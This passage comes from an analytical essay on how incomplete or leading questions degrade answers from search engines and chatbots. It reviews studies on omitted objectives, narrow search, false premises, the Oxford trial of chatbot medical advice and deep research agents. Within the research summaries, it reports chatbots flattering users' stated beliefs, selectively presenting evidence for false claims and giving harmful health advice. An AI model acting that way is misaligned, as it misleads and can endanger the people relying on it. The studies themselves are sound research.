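The paper also describes Keeney's interviews with twelve executives of Seagate Software, which the disc-drive manufacturer Seagate was assembling from about a dozen acquired firms. He spent about an hour with each executive, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent them written lists to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, but the average executive had mentioned only 14, or 36%.

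The executives later agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence that they had overlooked objectives than individual ticks would be, since an executive may accept a colleague's objective without having overlooked it. Still, when someone asks a question on behalf of an organisation, even a full list of their own objectives may omit much of what the organisation wants.

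### Whether a tick shows that an objective mattered

Recognising an objective on a list is easier than recalling it, and ticking a box takes little effort. The share of objectives counted as omitted might therefore partly reflect how sensible the listed items sounded.

Bond and colleagues reply that participants were anonymous and had little reason to appear thorough, and that people would hardly give high ratings to objectives they had ticked for show. Participants also left about half of each master list unticked. These are good replies to the charge that people were showing off, but reading a list can also persuade someone that an aim matters when it had played no part in their thinking, and they would then honestly rate it highly. The mentoring item is a weak check on this, because mentoring is an odd thing to want from a summer internship.

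Overlap between items is another difficulty. The internship list included a better résumé, better prospects of full-time job offers and a well-recognised company. A student who wrote down one of these and did not match it to the others would appear to have omitted two objectives. Bond and colleagues noticed the opposite mistake, with participants matching too generously, as when one matched an enjoyable environment to making good networking contacts. The researchers think such matches made people's own lists look more complete than they were. Without a count of each mistake, it is hard to say which had more effect.

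The researchers also considered whether participants had not tried hard enough. If so, they argued, those who listed the fewest objectives should have recognised the most new ones later. The correlation between the number listed and the number of new ones recognised was slightly positive, at 0.18, and not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out low effort, because a conscientious person would probably both list more and tick more, which could hide the effect of low effort in others.

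Even real omissions may not affect the choice. Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions. Forgetting about pay does no harm if every internship pays about the same, or if the best-paid one is also ahead on the objectives the student listed. Their follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), gives the example of a decision with thirty objectives, of which only five might be needed for a formal comparison of the final options. So an answer based on half of someone's objectives doesn't necessarily lose half its value.

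The follow-up also repeated the original result. Twenty doctoral students choosing dissertation topics initially failed to list 56% of the objectives they later ticked. Among 158 MBA students, the share was 49%, although two of the three groups had received some help. These repeats make the basic count more credible, but the same researchers used much the same method with similar participants. If the master list inflated the original figure, it would have inflated these too.

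### Which prompts help people list more

Bond and colleagues suspected that people miss objectives because they think too shallowly, stopping before they have exhausted a topic, or too narrowly, overlooking whole topics. They asked students why they had missed objectives for choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 36% described shallow thinking and 49% narrow thinking.

For further evidence of narrow thinking, they returned to the 2008 data and divided each master list into four categories. For each participant, they ranked the categories by how many objectives in each the participant had listed without help. In the first study, the top category contained an average of 2.60 such objectives, compared with the 1.84 expected if categories made no difference. The bottom category contained 0.58, compared with an expected 1.36.

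However, ranking the categories this way produces such a pattern even by chance. Suppose a person ticks twelve objectives, three in each of four categories, and had listed six of them at random. Each category would contain 1.5 of the listed objectives on average, but the fullest would average 2.36 and the emptiest 0.64. These differences are at least as large as the ones in the study. The same selection effect makes the best-fitting of many drafts look better than it is. The reanalysis therefore gives little evidence about whether people think narrowly.

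In the experiments, one group of MBA students received four sample objectives before starting their lists. They later recognised 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. Examples can draw attention away from other objectives, and three of these four were about reputation or ranking. Another group, given headings such as "professional costs" and "personal benefits", wrote longer lists than the students without help but missed just as many objectives on the master list.

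A second attempt was more productive when people believed they had missed something. In the last experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts. Five of the prompts began with a message that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can add more.

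| Prompt for the second attempt | Average number added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Message, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Message, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Message, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Message, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Message, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

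Asking people to check their lists did very little. The message made a large difference, and higher targets added more. The headings did not reliably improve on the message alone. These results suggest that people left out many objectives at first because they stopped too early, so their first lists are a poor measure of what they could state.

The prompts may have worked less well than the table suggests. The table counts new entries, not how many of the missed objectives on the master list those entries covered, and the experiment with headings had already shown that a longer list is not necessarily more complete. Participants rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28), but most had just read that missing objectives are equally important, which may have influenced the ratings.

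Bond and colleagues recommend that people first make a list alone and then try to roughly double it. Headings can help them add to the list, and a ready-made list should come last. An AI system that opens with a menu of likely aims would reverse this order. It would save the user effort, but the experiment with sample objectives suggests that the user might overlook aims not on the menu.

### How experts handle a layperson's question

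People who answer questions for a living rarely ask for a full list of objectives. Freeman and colleagues interviewed 26 of them, including health professionals, attorneys, librarians and a hotel concierge, about questions with no straightforward answer, and identified three strategies.

Experts *zoom in* when a question is too broad. When a guest asks for the best restaurant on the Las Vegas Strip, the concierge first asks what type of food they want, because knowing only their budget would leave too many possibilities. One travel agent finds that clients dislike stating a budget, so she describes a cheaper destination and a luxurious one, then adjusts her suggestions to their reactions.

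They *zoom out* when a question is too narrow or rests on a mistaken assumption. For example, an imprisoned client asked his attorney whether he would win a new trial. The attorney said the more important question was whether he was willing to risk the longer sentence a retrial could bring.

When a question doesn't state the need behind it, experts reframe the question. A patient asked a diabetes nurse, "Will I need insulin forever?" The nurse asked why the patient wanted to know and learned that the patient was worried about qualifying for weight-loss medication, so they talked about weight loss instead.

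The choice of strategy would matter to the shop manager. Zooming in, by asking whether she meant sales before or after returns, would make the ranking more exact but no more useful for staffing. Zooming out, by mentioning that the city-centre branch has thirty staff and the suburban one eight, would not require her to explain anything. Reframing would mean asking what she planned to do with the answer. Freeman and colleagues note that existing systems that ask for clarification mostly narrow down a set of known answers. This is closest to zooming in, so a system may ask several clarifying questions without learning the user's aim.

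Their study is small, and they call it preliminary. They interviewed only experts who could describe handling such questions, and did not ask the patients or clients whether the new question was the right one. An expert who had guessed the need wrongly might never have found out. They propose that AI systems adopt the three strategies, but they did not test whether this would give users better answers.

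## Search terms that carry the user's belief: the narrow search experiments

A question can contain the asker's guess at the answer, as well as leaving out part of the aim. A question whose wording suggests its answer is called a *leading question*. If the shop manager suspects that the city-centre branch is overstretched, she might search for "signs that a busy shop is understaffed". She wants to know whether the branch is understaffed, but most pages that match her words will describe shops that are.

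*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, of searches whose terms reflect the user's beliefs. In most of them, the person's aim was an accurate belief about something like the health effects of caffeine. The search term was the proxy for that aim, and the search engine ranked pages by their relevance to the term. In the *narrow search effect*, people's beliefs influence their search terms, and a system that optimises for relevance returns results that lean the same way. As a result, people change their minds less than they would after a broader search.

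### From belief to search term

In Study 1a, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote search terms to learn more about them. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Most terms were neutral, but people who held a belief more strongly tended to write terms that leaned towards it. The correlations were between 0.13 and 0.24, so belief accounted for only about 2% to 6% of the variation in which way the terms leaned.

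The link was stronger when people chose the topic. In Study 1b, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% said they had picked their term to confirm what they believed, and the correlation was still 0.31 without them. People may not report such motives accurately, but the result is plausible. Someone who suspects that coffee is harmful might honestly be trying to check when they search for "coffee health risks".

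One-sided terms are also common outside experiments. Of the 73 most popular caffeine-related searches on Google, 26% leaned one way.

### From search term to belief

Leung and Urminsky tested the effect of one-sided search terms by randomly assigning people one of two opposite terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Each person searched Google for their term and then rated their opinion. Random assignment makes the two groups similar beforehand, so a difference afterwards must come from the term. The table gives this difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

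| Topic | Terms that leaned one way (Study 1a) | Correlation of belief with term (Study 1a) | Effect of opposite terms, Google (Studies 2a to 2f) | Effect of opposite terms, ChatGPT (Study 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | misprinted |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
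| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

The instruction to search for "benefits" might itself have influenced people's beliefs. To test this, the researchers showed 251 people the same page of search results, but told some that the results were for caffeine's benefits, some for its risks and some for both. Beliefs did not differ between the groups, so the wording alone had no detectable effect. The control covered only caffeine, but there is no obvious reason to expect a different result for the other topics.

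In Study 2g, people named a food or drink and wrote their own search term for it. The researchers' search engine secretly replaced that term with the item's name followed by "health benefits" or "health risks". People who saw the benefits results rated the item healthier than those who saw the risks results (4.30 against 3.62). The paper gives the effect size as 1.97, but the reported test statistic implies about 0.35. The printed figure is close to the standard deviation of the ratings, so it may be a standard deviation printed in the wrong place. Both groups found the results about equally useful and relevant, even though the search engine had replaced their terms.

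Study 3 used answers from ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, instead of search results. The answers mentioned the opposing view, but opposite terms still moved beliefs apart by about half a standard deviation on three topics. For caffeine, the paper reports an effect of 0.1 and a p-value below 0.001, which cannot both be correct. With about 194 people per topic, an effect of 0.1 would give a p-value of about 0.5. If the p-value is correct, the effect was at least about 0.48.

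A one-sided search can also change what people do. In Study 5, 346 Dutch undergraduates searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

These experiments show what happens when people search one-sidedly, but not how much this matters when people choose their own terms. Study 4 is the best guide to that. In it, 751 people reported their beliefs about caffeine before and after a search. Half used their own terms, and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those using their own terms, a one-point difference in prior belief was associated with a 0.64-point difference afterwards, compared with 0.55 points among those using the balanced term.

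The reduction is statistically significant but modest, since the direction of people's search terms accounted for about 7% of the link between their earlier and later beliefs. This fits the weak correlations in the first studies. Most people type neutral terms, so the overall effect can be small even if a one-sided term has a large effect on the person who types it.

### Correcting the search term or the results

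The researchers first tried to get users to correct the problem by having some participants in Study 6 do a second caffeine search. If these participants had noticed that their first results were one-sided, their final beliefs should have depended less on their initial ones. The correlation between initial and final beliefs was instead higher after two searches (0.73) than after one (0.58), though the difference was not statistically significant.

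Study 7 asked people to consider how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite search term. When they did this only after searching and rating their beliefs, the benefits group was 1.67 points more positive than the risks group. When they did so before searching, the gap was 0.87 points. Leung and Urminsky say such prompts have limited efficacy, but halving the gap is a useful gain for one question. However, the prompt gave participants the opposite term, whereas people searching on their own would have to notice that their term leaned one way.

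The other approach changed what the system returned. In Study 8a, participants searched for caffeine's health effects in their own words, but some saw results for a balanced term instead. This group's beliefs fell between those of people who saw only benefits and those of people who saw only risks. People who saw results for their own terms were about as negative as those who saw only risks.

Three later studies compared ordinary answers with broader ones. Higher numbers mean a more favourable belief about caffeine or how thinking abilities change with age.

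| Study | Participants | What the system returned in the broader condition | Belief after ordinary answer | Belief after broader answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8b, age and thinking | 770 | Search results from both perspectives | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| 9a, caffeine | 193 | Results for the user's term, alternating with results for a balanced term | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| 9b, age and thinking | 793 | A chatbot answer covering several perspectives | 3.40 | 3.98 |

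Study 9b, which used a chatbot, is closest to how people now use AI systems. Both versions of the chatbot answered the user's own query in about 250 words, but one was instructed to be relevant and accurate, and the other to be balanced and cover several perspectives. A developer could add such an instruction far more easily than rebuild a search engine.

In all four studies, participants rated the broader answers about as useful and relevant as the ordinary ones. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the answers were equally useful. Each participant also saw only one version, so people with narrow results could not mark them down for what was missing. A developer relying on user ratings would therefore have little reason either to broaden answers or to keep them narrow.

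### Biased input or Goodhart's law

A one-sided search term, like the manager's question about sales, is a poor proxy from the start, so Goodhart's law applies only if ranking more strictly by relevance makes the results worse. The omission model shows how this could happen if we treat the ten places on a results page as the limited resource.

Suppose someone types "caffeine health risks" but wants to know whether caffeine is good for them overall. As an illustration, let the value of the results page be √r + √b, where r is the number of results about risks and b the number about benefits.

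| Ranking by relevance | About risks | About benefits | Off topic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 |
| Moderate | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4.45 |
| Strict | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

Stricter ranking helps at first by removing pages that are no use to anyone. After that, it can improve the match only by removing pages about benefits. With the neutral term "caffeine health effects", strict ranking might return five pages of each kind, worth 4.47, and there would be no decline. So relevance is a good target unless the term is one-sided and the ranking is strict enough to exclude the other side.

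The experiments are consistent with this pattern but don't establish it. They compare narrow results with broader ones but don't test several degrees of strictness. They also measure whether beliefs changed, without scoring them against a correct answer. A question like whether caffeine is healthy may have no single correct rating. Biased input is enough to explain the findings, though Goodhart's law could plausibly also apply to systems that rank very strictly.

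### The case for narrow results

Relevance ranking screens out a great deal of poor or unrelated material, and many questions have no other side. As Leung and Urminsky point out, someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours gains nothing from learning its height. A one-sided search term can also express the user's aim accurately. A pregnant woman who already knows why she likes coffee may want to read only about the risks, and a page half about benefits would waste her time.

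Broadening search results can also bring in falsehoods. Leung and Urminsky give the example of searches about where Barack Obama was born, where broader results would expose some users to more misinformation and dilute it for others. In Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias*, Leung says the team still needs to find out when broadening would increase exposure to inaccurate content.

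They reply in part that broadening did not seem to conflict with users' goals on the topics they tested. They also claim a benefit only when users' beliefs influence their search terms, the results depend on the direction of the term, and the beliefs are open to change. A mixed answer can keep what the user asked for and add what the user may have missed.

Another option is to let the user decide. In a survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button. But those who most need the button may not press it, because they don't realise their term is one-sided. For most questions about health or policy, a mixed answer that puts the requested side first seems a better default, since a few lines about the other side are a small loss to the pregnant woman and may greatly help someone with a mistaken belief.

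### Leading questions and newer models

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and later work shows only indirectly what has changed. The best-known recent study is a 2026 audit of health answers by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open*. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that in February 2025 the researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead someone to ineffective treatment or harm. They judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

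Some of the questions were plainly leading. One asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits (The Nightly, *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*). Tiller told NBC News that someone who believes in raw milk will already use search terms "primed with that kind of language" (reported by HealthDay, 2026).

However, the audit did not include neutral versions of the same questions, so it cannot show how much the leading wording contributed to the bad answers. The researchers also chose questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common such answers are. The chatbots are also no longer current. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists them as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2, all of which date from 2024 or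 earlier.

Newer chatbots did better on ordinary questions about a wrist injury. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, which tested chatbots including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers, none of them potentially harmful. But the questions were different, so the improvement may have little to do with the models.

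The audit also shows how broadening can go wrong. When the researchers asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, chatbots often called these unproven but then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. The researchers call this *false balance* because it gives scientific and unscientific claims equal weight. Telling a chatbot to cover several perspectives could make it worse. On a settled question, a good answer should correct the premise and give each claim space in proportion to its evidence.

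#### Wording when the evidence stays the same

A leading question can affect both which evidence a system finds and how it reads that evidence. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) isolated the second effect by giving eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, clinical trial abstracts with oppositely worded questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model judged which way each answer said the evidence pointed.

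Two answers to the same question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for answers to oppositely worded questions. Opposite wording therefore reduced agreement by about four percentage points, much less than the 24% disagreement between answers to the same question. The gap grew to nearly eight points in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view. The wording of a single question thus makes little difference to a chatbot's conclusion if the chatbot already has balanced evidence, but one that searches with the user's own words isn't guaranteed to have it.

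#### False premises

Models have more trouble when the question assumes something false. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into questions at five levels, from a neutral query to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true. They tested models as of December 2025, with and without *reasoning* (writing out intermediate steps before answering). Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to dispute false claims in 26% to 42% of cases, and in 37% to 70% at the most demanding level.

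The figures for the strongest wording need some care, because a user who demands an article supporting a claim may be preparing for a debate and need a one-sided article. If they believe the claim and want to know more, the same article answers the request literally but leaves them worse informed. The researchers also counted neutral replies to false claims as failures. Still, agreement rose with stronger wording at the lower levels too.

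Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported false claims. In 43% of these answers, the model presented evidence selectively, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. This resembles a narrow search, except that the model selects the evidence in its own reasoning.

Small changes in how users state a belief also affect models' answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions and found that users' opinions could sway every model. The effect was strongest when the wording presented the opinion as shared with the model, such as "we think", and weakest when the user attributed the opinion to another AI.

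#### An experiment with a correct answer

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) use a task with a correct answer, which Leung and Urminsky's studies lack. They asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants told a GPT-5.1 chatbot their current guess, and it gave them another example. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people would first guess something narrower, such as "increases by two".

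| How the chatbot chose examples | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| To contradict the guess while obeying the rule | 14.1% |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |

Without special instructions, the chatbot was about as unhelpful as one set up to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount.

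Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen to a perfectly rational person who assumes that the examples are unselected. Let p(h) be the person's belief in each hypothesis h, and p(d) the probability they give to seeing example d. If they draw a guess from these beliefs and the chatbot draws an example that fits it, each example appears with probability p(d), as the person already expected. By Bayes' rule, their belief in h after seeing d is p(d|h)p(h)/p(d). Averaging this over all examples, weighted by p(d), gives p(h) again, so on average people move no closer to the truth. But a person who keeps seeing examples that fit a single guess will become more certain of it.

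The same reasoning applies to search results. Suppose someone thinks caffeine is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and expects two-thirds of pages to report risks if it is harmful and one-third if it is not. Three randomly chosen pages that all report risks would justify odds of 8 to 1 that it is harmful. If the pages report risks only because the person typed "risks", the odds should stay even. A person can mistake such pages for a random sample without favouring evidence that suits them, and someone who gives an AI analyst a hypothesis to test may make a similar mistake.

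In the number game, examples chosen without regard to a person's guess worked about twice as well as examples chosen to contradict it, though the game is artificial and more people dropped out of the group with random examples than out of the others. If the same holds for search, a system should look up the neutral version of a leading question, because adding pages from the opposite side would still let the user's guess determine what they see. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing did this only sometimes, for example by turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", and the narrow search effect still appeared when they tested Bing on searches about caffeine.

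## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

People who describe a headache to a chatbot usually want to know what is wrong and how soon they need help. The chatbot can assume that aim, but it has no access to facts that the person leaves out. Similarly, Kimball's engineer explained what he wanted to estimate but not where his nineteen numbers came from.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from the Oxford Internet Institute, of how well chatbots help when members of the public describe the problem. The trial recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

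### The trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as pneumonia, gallstones and kidney stones, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate.

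Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a course of action and named all the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers collected 600 answers per group and counted an answer's conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked the same two questions.

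| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using any other method | a little under half | about the same as chatbot users |

The control group's figure for naming a relevant condition is an estimate, based on the finding that its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Chatbot users did significantly worse than the control group on this measure, although the paper's abstract says only that they did no better.

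The models alone scored about 60 percentage points higher than the people using them at identifying conditions, but only about 12 points higher at choosing a course of action. The course of action matters more to a patient, and a participant who gave the model the whole scenario and followed its advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly about 44% of the time.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap for conditions. Wrong entries carried no penalty, so a longer list had a better chance of including a correct one. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may well have listed more.

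### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues found that a relevant condition came up at some point in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, an average of about 69%. The score was therefore about 26 points lower in the conversations than for the models alone, and at least another 34 points lower in the participants' final answers. More than half of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

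To find out what went wrong in the conversations, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, though in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

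*Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times report reprinted by CNA, says about half of the mistakes appeared to be the user's. That reads too much into the 16 transcripts, which had incomplete opening messages but did not all end in mistakes. Patients often give doctors incomplete accounts too, and the doctors ask about the rest. Bean made this point to the newspaper, asking whether it was "partly the model's responsibility to know what to ask". The transcript counts cannot measure the benefit of better questioning, because they combine participants who added symptoms when the model asked with those who volunteered them.

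Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages, but only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of such a bleed. The advice to the first participant was still poor, because the symptoms they mentioned can also indicate meningitis. The model should have asked how the headache began or recommended urgent care.

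The models made some of the errors themselves. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, a model wrote mainly about a minor term in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia".

The larger loss came when participants turned the model's suggestions into a final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants named at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Someone who copied every suggestion would have had about a 69% chance of naming a relevant condition, twice the participants' rate.

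Missing facts may also have contributed to this loss. When a user mentions only "stomach pain", the model has to offer several possible causes, and the user has little basis for choosing among them. Details such as where the pain is and how often it comes let the model put the most likely cause first and explain why.

Participants did not seem to notice that the chatbots had failed to help. Those who used GPT-4o were as confident in their choice of action as the control group, and were more likely to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

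### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical chatbots with questions from licensing exams, which clearly state the facts needed for an answer. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, suspected that these questions were a poor proxy for how well chatbots work for real patients.

The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of exam questions. They compared the models' exam scores with the participants' scores on conditions and actions for each model and scenario. The models' scores were higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

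Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results, so they did not indicate which scenarios would cause trouble. Developers therefore could not simply adjust for the gap, as they could if users always scored, say, forty points lower. The trial provides less evidence on whether a model with better exam results would help people more, because it included only three models.

Another common test replaces the patient with a second AI system. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, instructing it to use everyday language and not invent symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, doing better than real people on both. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose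 a wrong one.

The simulations only weakly predicted which scenarios people found difficult. When simulated patients did ten points better at choosing an action in one scenario than in another, real participants did only about two to three points better. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

Research outside medicine has found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 AI systems simulating users. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones and also warns that simulations can make chatbots look better than they are. A developer who improves a chatbot against simulated patients might miss the failures that matter most to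 real patients.

### Invented patients and withdrawn models

Ethan Goh of Stanford University objected, in the same newspaper report, that people may talk to a chatbot differently about a made-up illness than about their own. Participants could not feel the symptoms, and they had less reason to press for a good answer. But they had a written account of their symptoms, which most patients don't have. The scenarios could have made the task harder or easier than in real life.

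The models were also old by the time the paper came out. According to CNA, an OpenAI spokesperson said that current ChatGPT models are significantly better at health questions than the since-retired model in the trial, and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. These claims rest on OpenAI's internal data. More follow-up questions would help with the problem of models not asking, but would not guarantee that people use the answers better.

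Studies that give newer models complete cases offer mixed support. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases from people who had described their symptoms in an online community. Each model chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care ten times per case. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was correct 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was wrong in 217 of 450 attempts, and in all but one of these it recommended more urgent care than necessary.

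Too much caution wastes time and money but is safer than too little. However, only two of that study's 45 cases were emergencies, so it could hardly have detected a tendency to miss them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health product, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. The product recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, although it recognised classic ones such as strokes. In borderline cases, its advice often changed when family or friends played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes recommended too little urgency.

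These tests may misrepresent how the models behave with patients. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers pose a case affects how many failures they record. For example, Kopka and colleagues required the model to pick one of three categories, so a model that would have asked a patient for more information could not. These tests had no human users, so they don't show whether people using newer models would do better than the Oxford participants.

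#### Chatbots that interview the user first

A Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), dealt with Goh's objection by using people's own symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to one of five versions of a chatbot running Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots usually do. Two asked the questions doctors learn to ask, including where the symptom is, when it began, how severe it is and how often it occurs. The other two chose their own questions.

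The researchers checked whether the chatbot's five suggestions included a diagnosis that participants said a health professional had given them. All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28% on average. The doctors' questions led to a correct suggestion in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% when the chatbot chose its own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

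This is good evidence that asking for missing facts helps, and the doctors' questions cover what the Oxford participant with gallstones left out. But only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong or out of date. The study also scored the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it. Its results are therefore most comparable to the Oxford finding that a relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations. They don't show whether interviewing would reduce the larger drop between what came up in conversation and what participants concluded.

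People also seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions before getting advice. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a blinded experiment in which participants rated a chatbot that sought context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. Such ratings are weak evidence of better advice, since GPT-4o users in the Oxford trial thought well of chatbots that had not helped them.

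### Missing facts and missing aims

One way to tell a missing aim from a missing fact is to ask what the user could add that would change the right answer. If the shop manager added that she wanted to hire staff, a good system would stop recommending the branch with the highest sales. If the headache patient added that he wanted to know whether he was in danger, the right answer would stay the same, because his aim was already clear, but the advice should become more urgent if he added that the pain had come on suddenly.

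The Oxford trial is therefore mostly about missing facts. It could hardly have found unstated aims, because the researchers gave every participant the same two questions to answer. Real patients' aims are sometimes less obvious. One patient, for example, asked a diabetes nurse about insulin because they were worried about weight-loss medication.

The participants' descriptions were a poor proxy for the illness, but the trial gives no evidence of Goodhart's law, because the researchers did not vary the optimisation pressure. Poor questions also explain only part of the fall in the score for conditions. The first 26 points came from incomplete descriptions and the models' own mistakes together. The rest came after the models had made a relevant suggestion, and a better question would have prevented that loss only if it had also led to a clearer answer.

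Missing facts should be easier for a system to handle than missing aims. Once the aim is known, an expert can work out which facts would change the answer. Patients with new symptoms mostly share an aim, so doctors can write the questions in advance. In the Google study, their standard questions worked at least as well as ones the chatbot chose. Nobody could write standard questions for everyone who asks which branch sold most, because the facts that matter depend on why they are asking.

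## Incomplete questions given to deep research agents

A *deep research agent* is an AI system that searches and reads in many steps, then writes a long report with citations. People ask these agents about anything, so standard questions like the doctors' would not work. Users often ask about subjects they don't know well and may notice what their question lacked only after reading the report.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how deep research agents handle questions that lack an important detail. Their test, UNDERSPEC-DR, is named after *underspecified questions*, which can be read in several ways that call for different answers.

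### What researchers added to their questions

The team first needed to know what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, spent two weeks asking DR Tulu, a small research agent, about their own work. If a report did not match what they expected, they revised the question and asked again until they were satisfied. DR Tulu could not hold a conversation, so each revised question had to make sense without the earlier ones.

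This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Most of it was of three kinds:

- *Scope*, such as a time, place, population or field, was missing from 45% of the 176 first questions.
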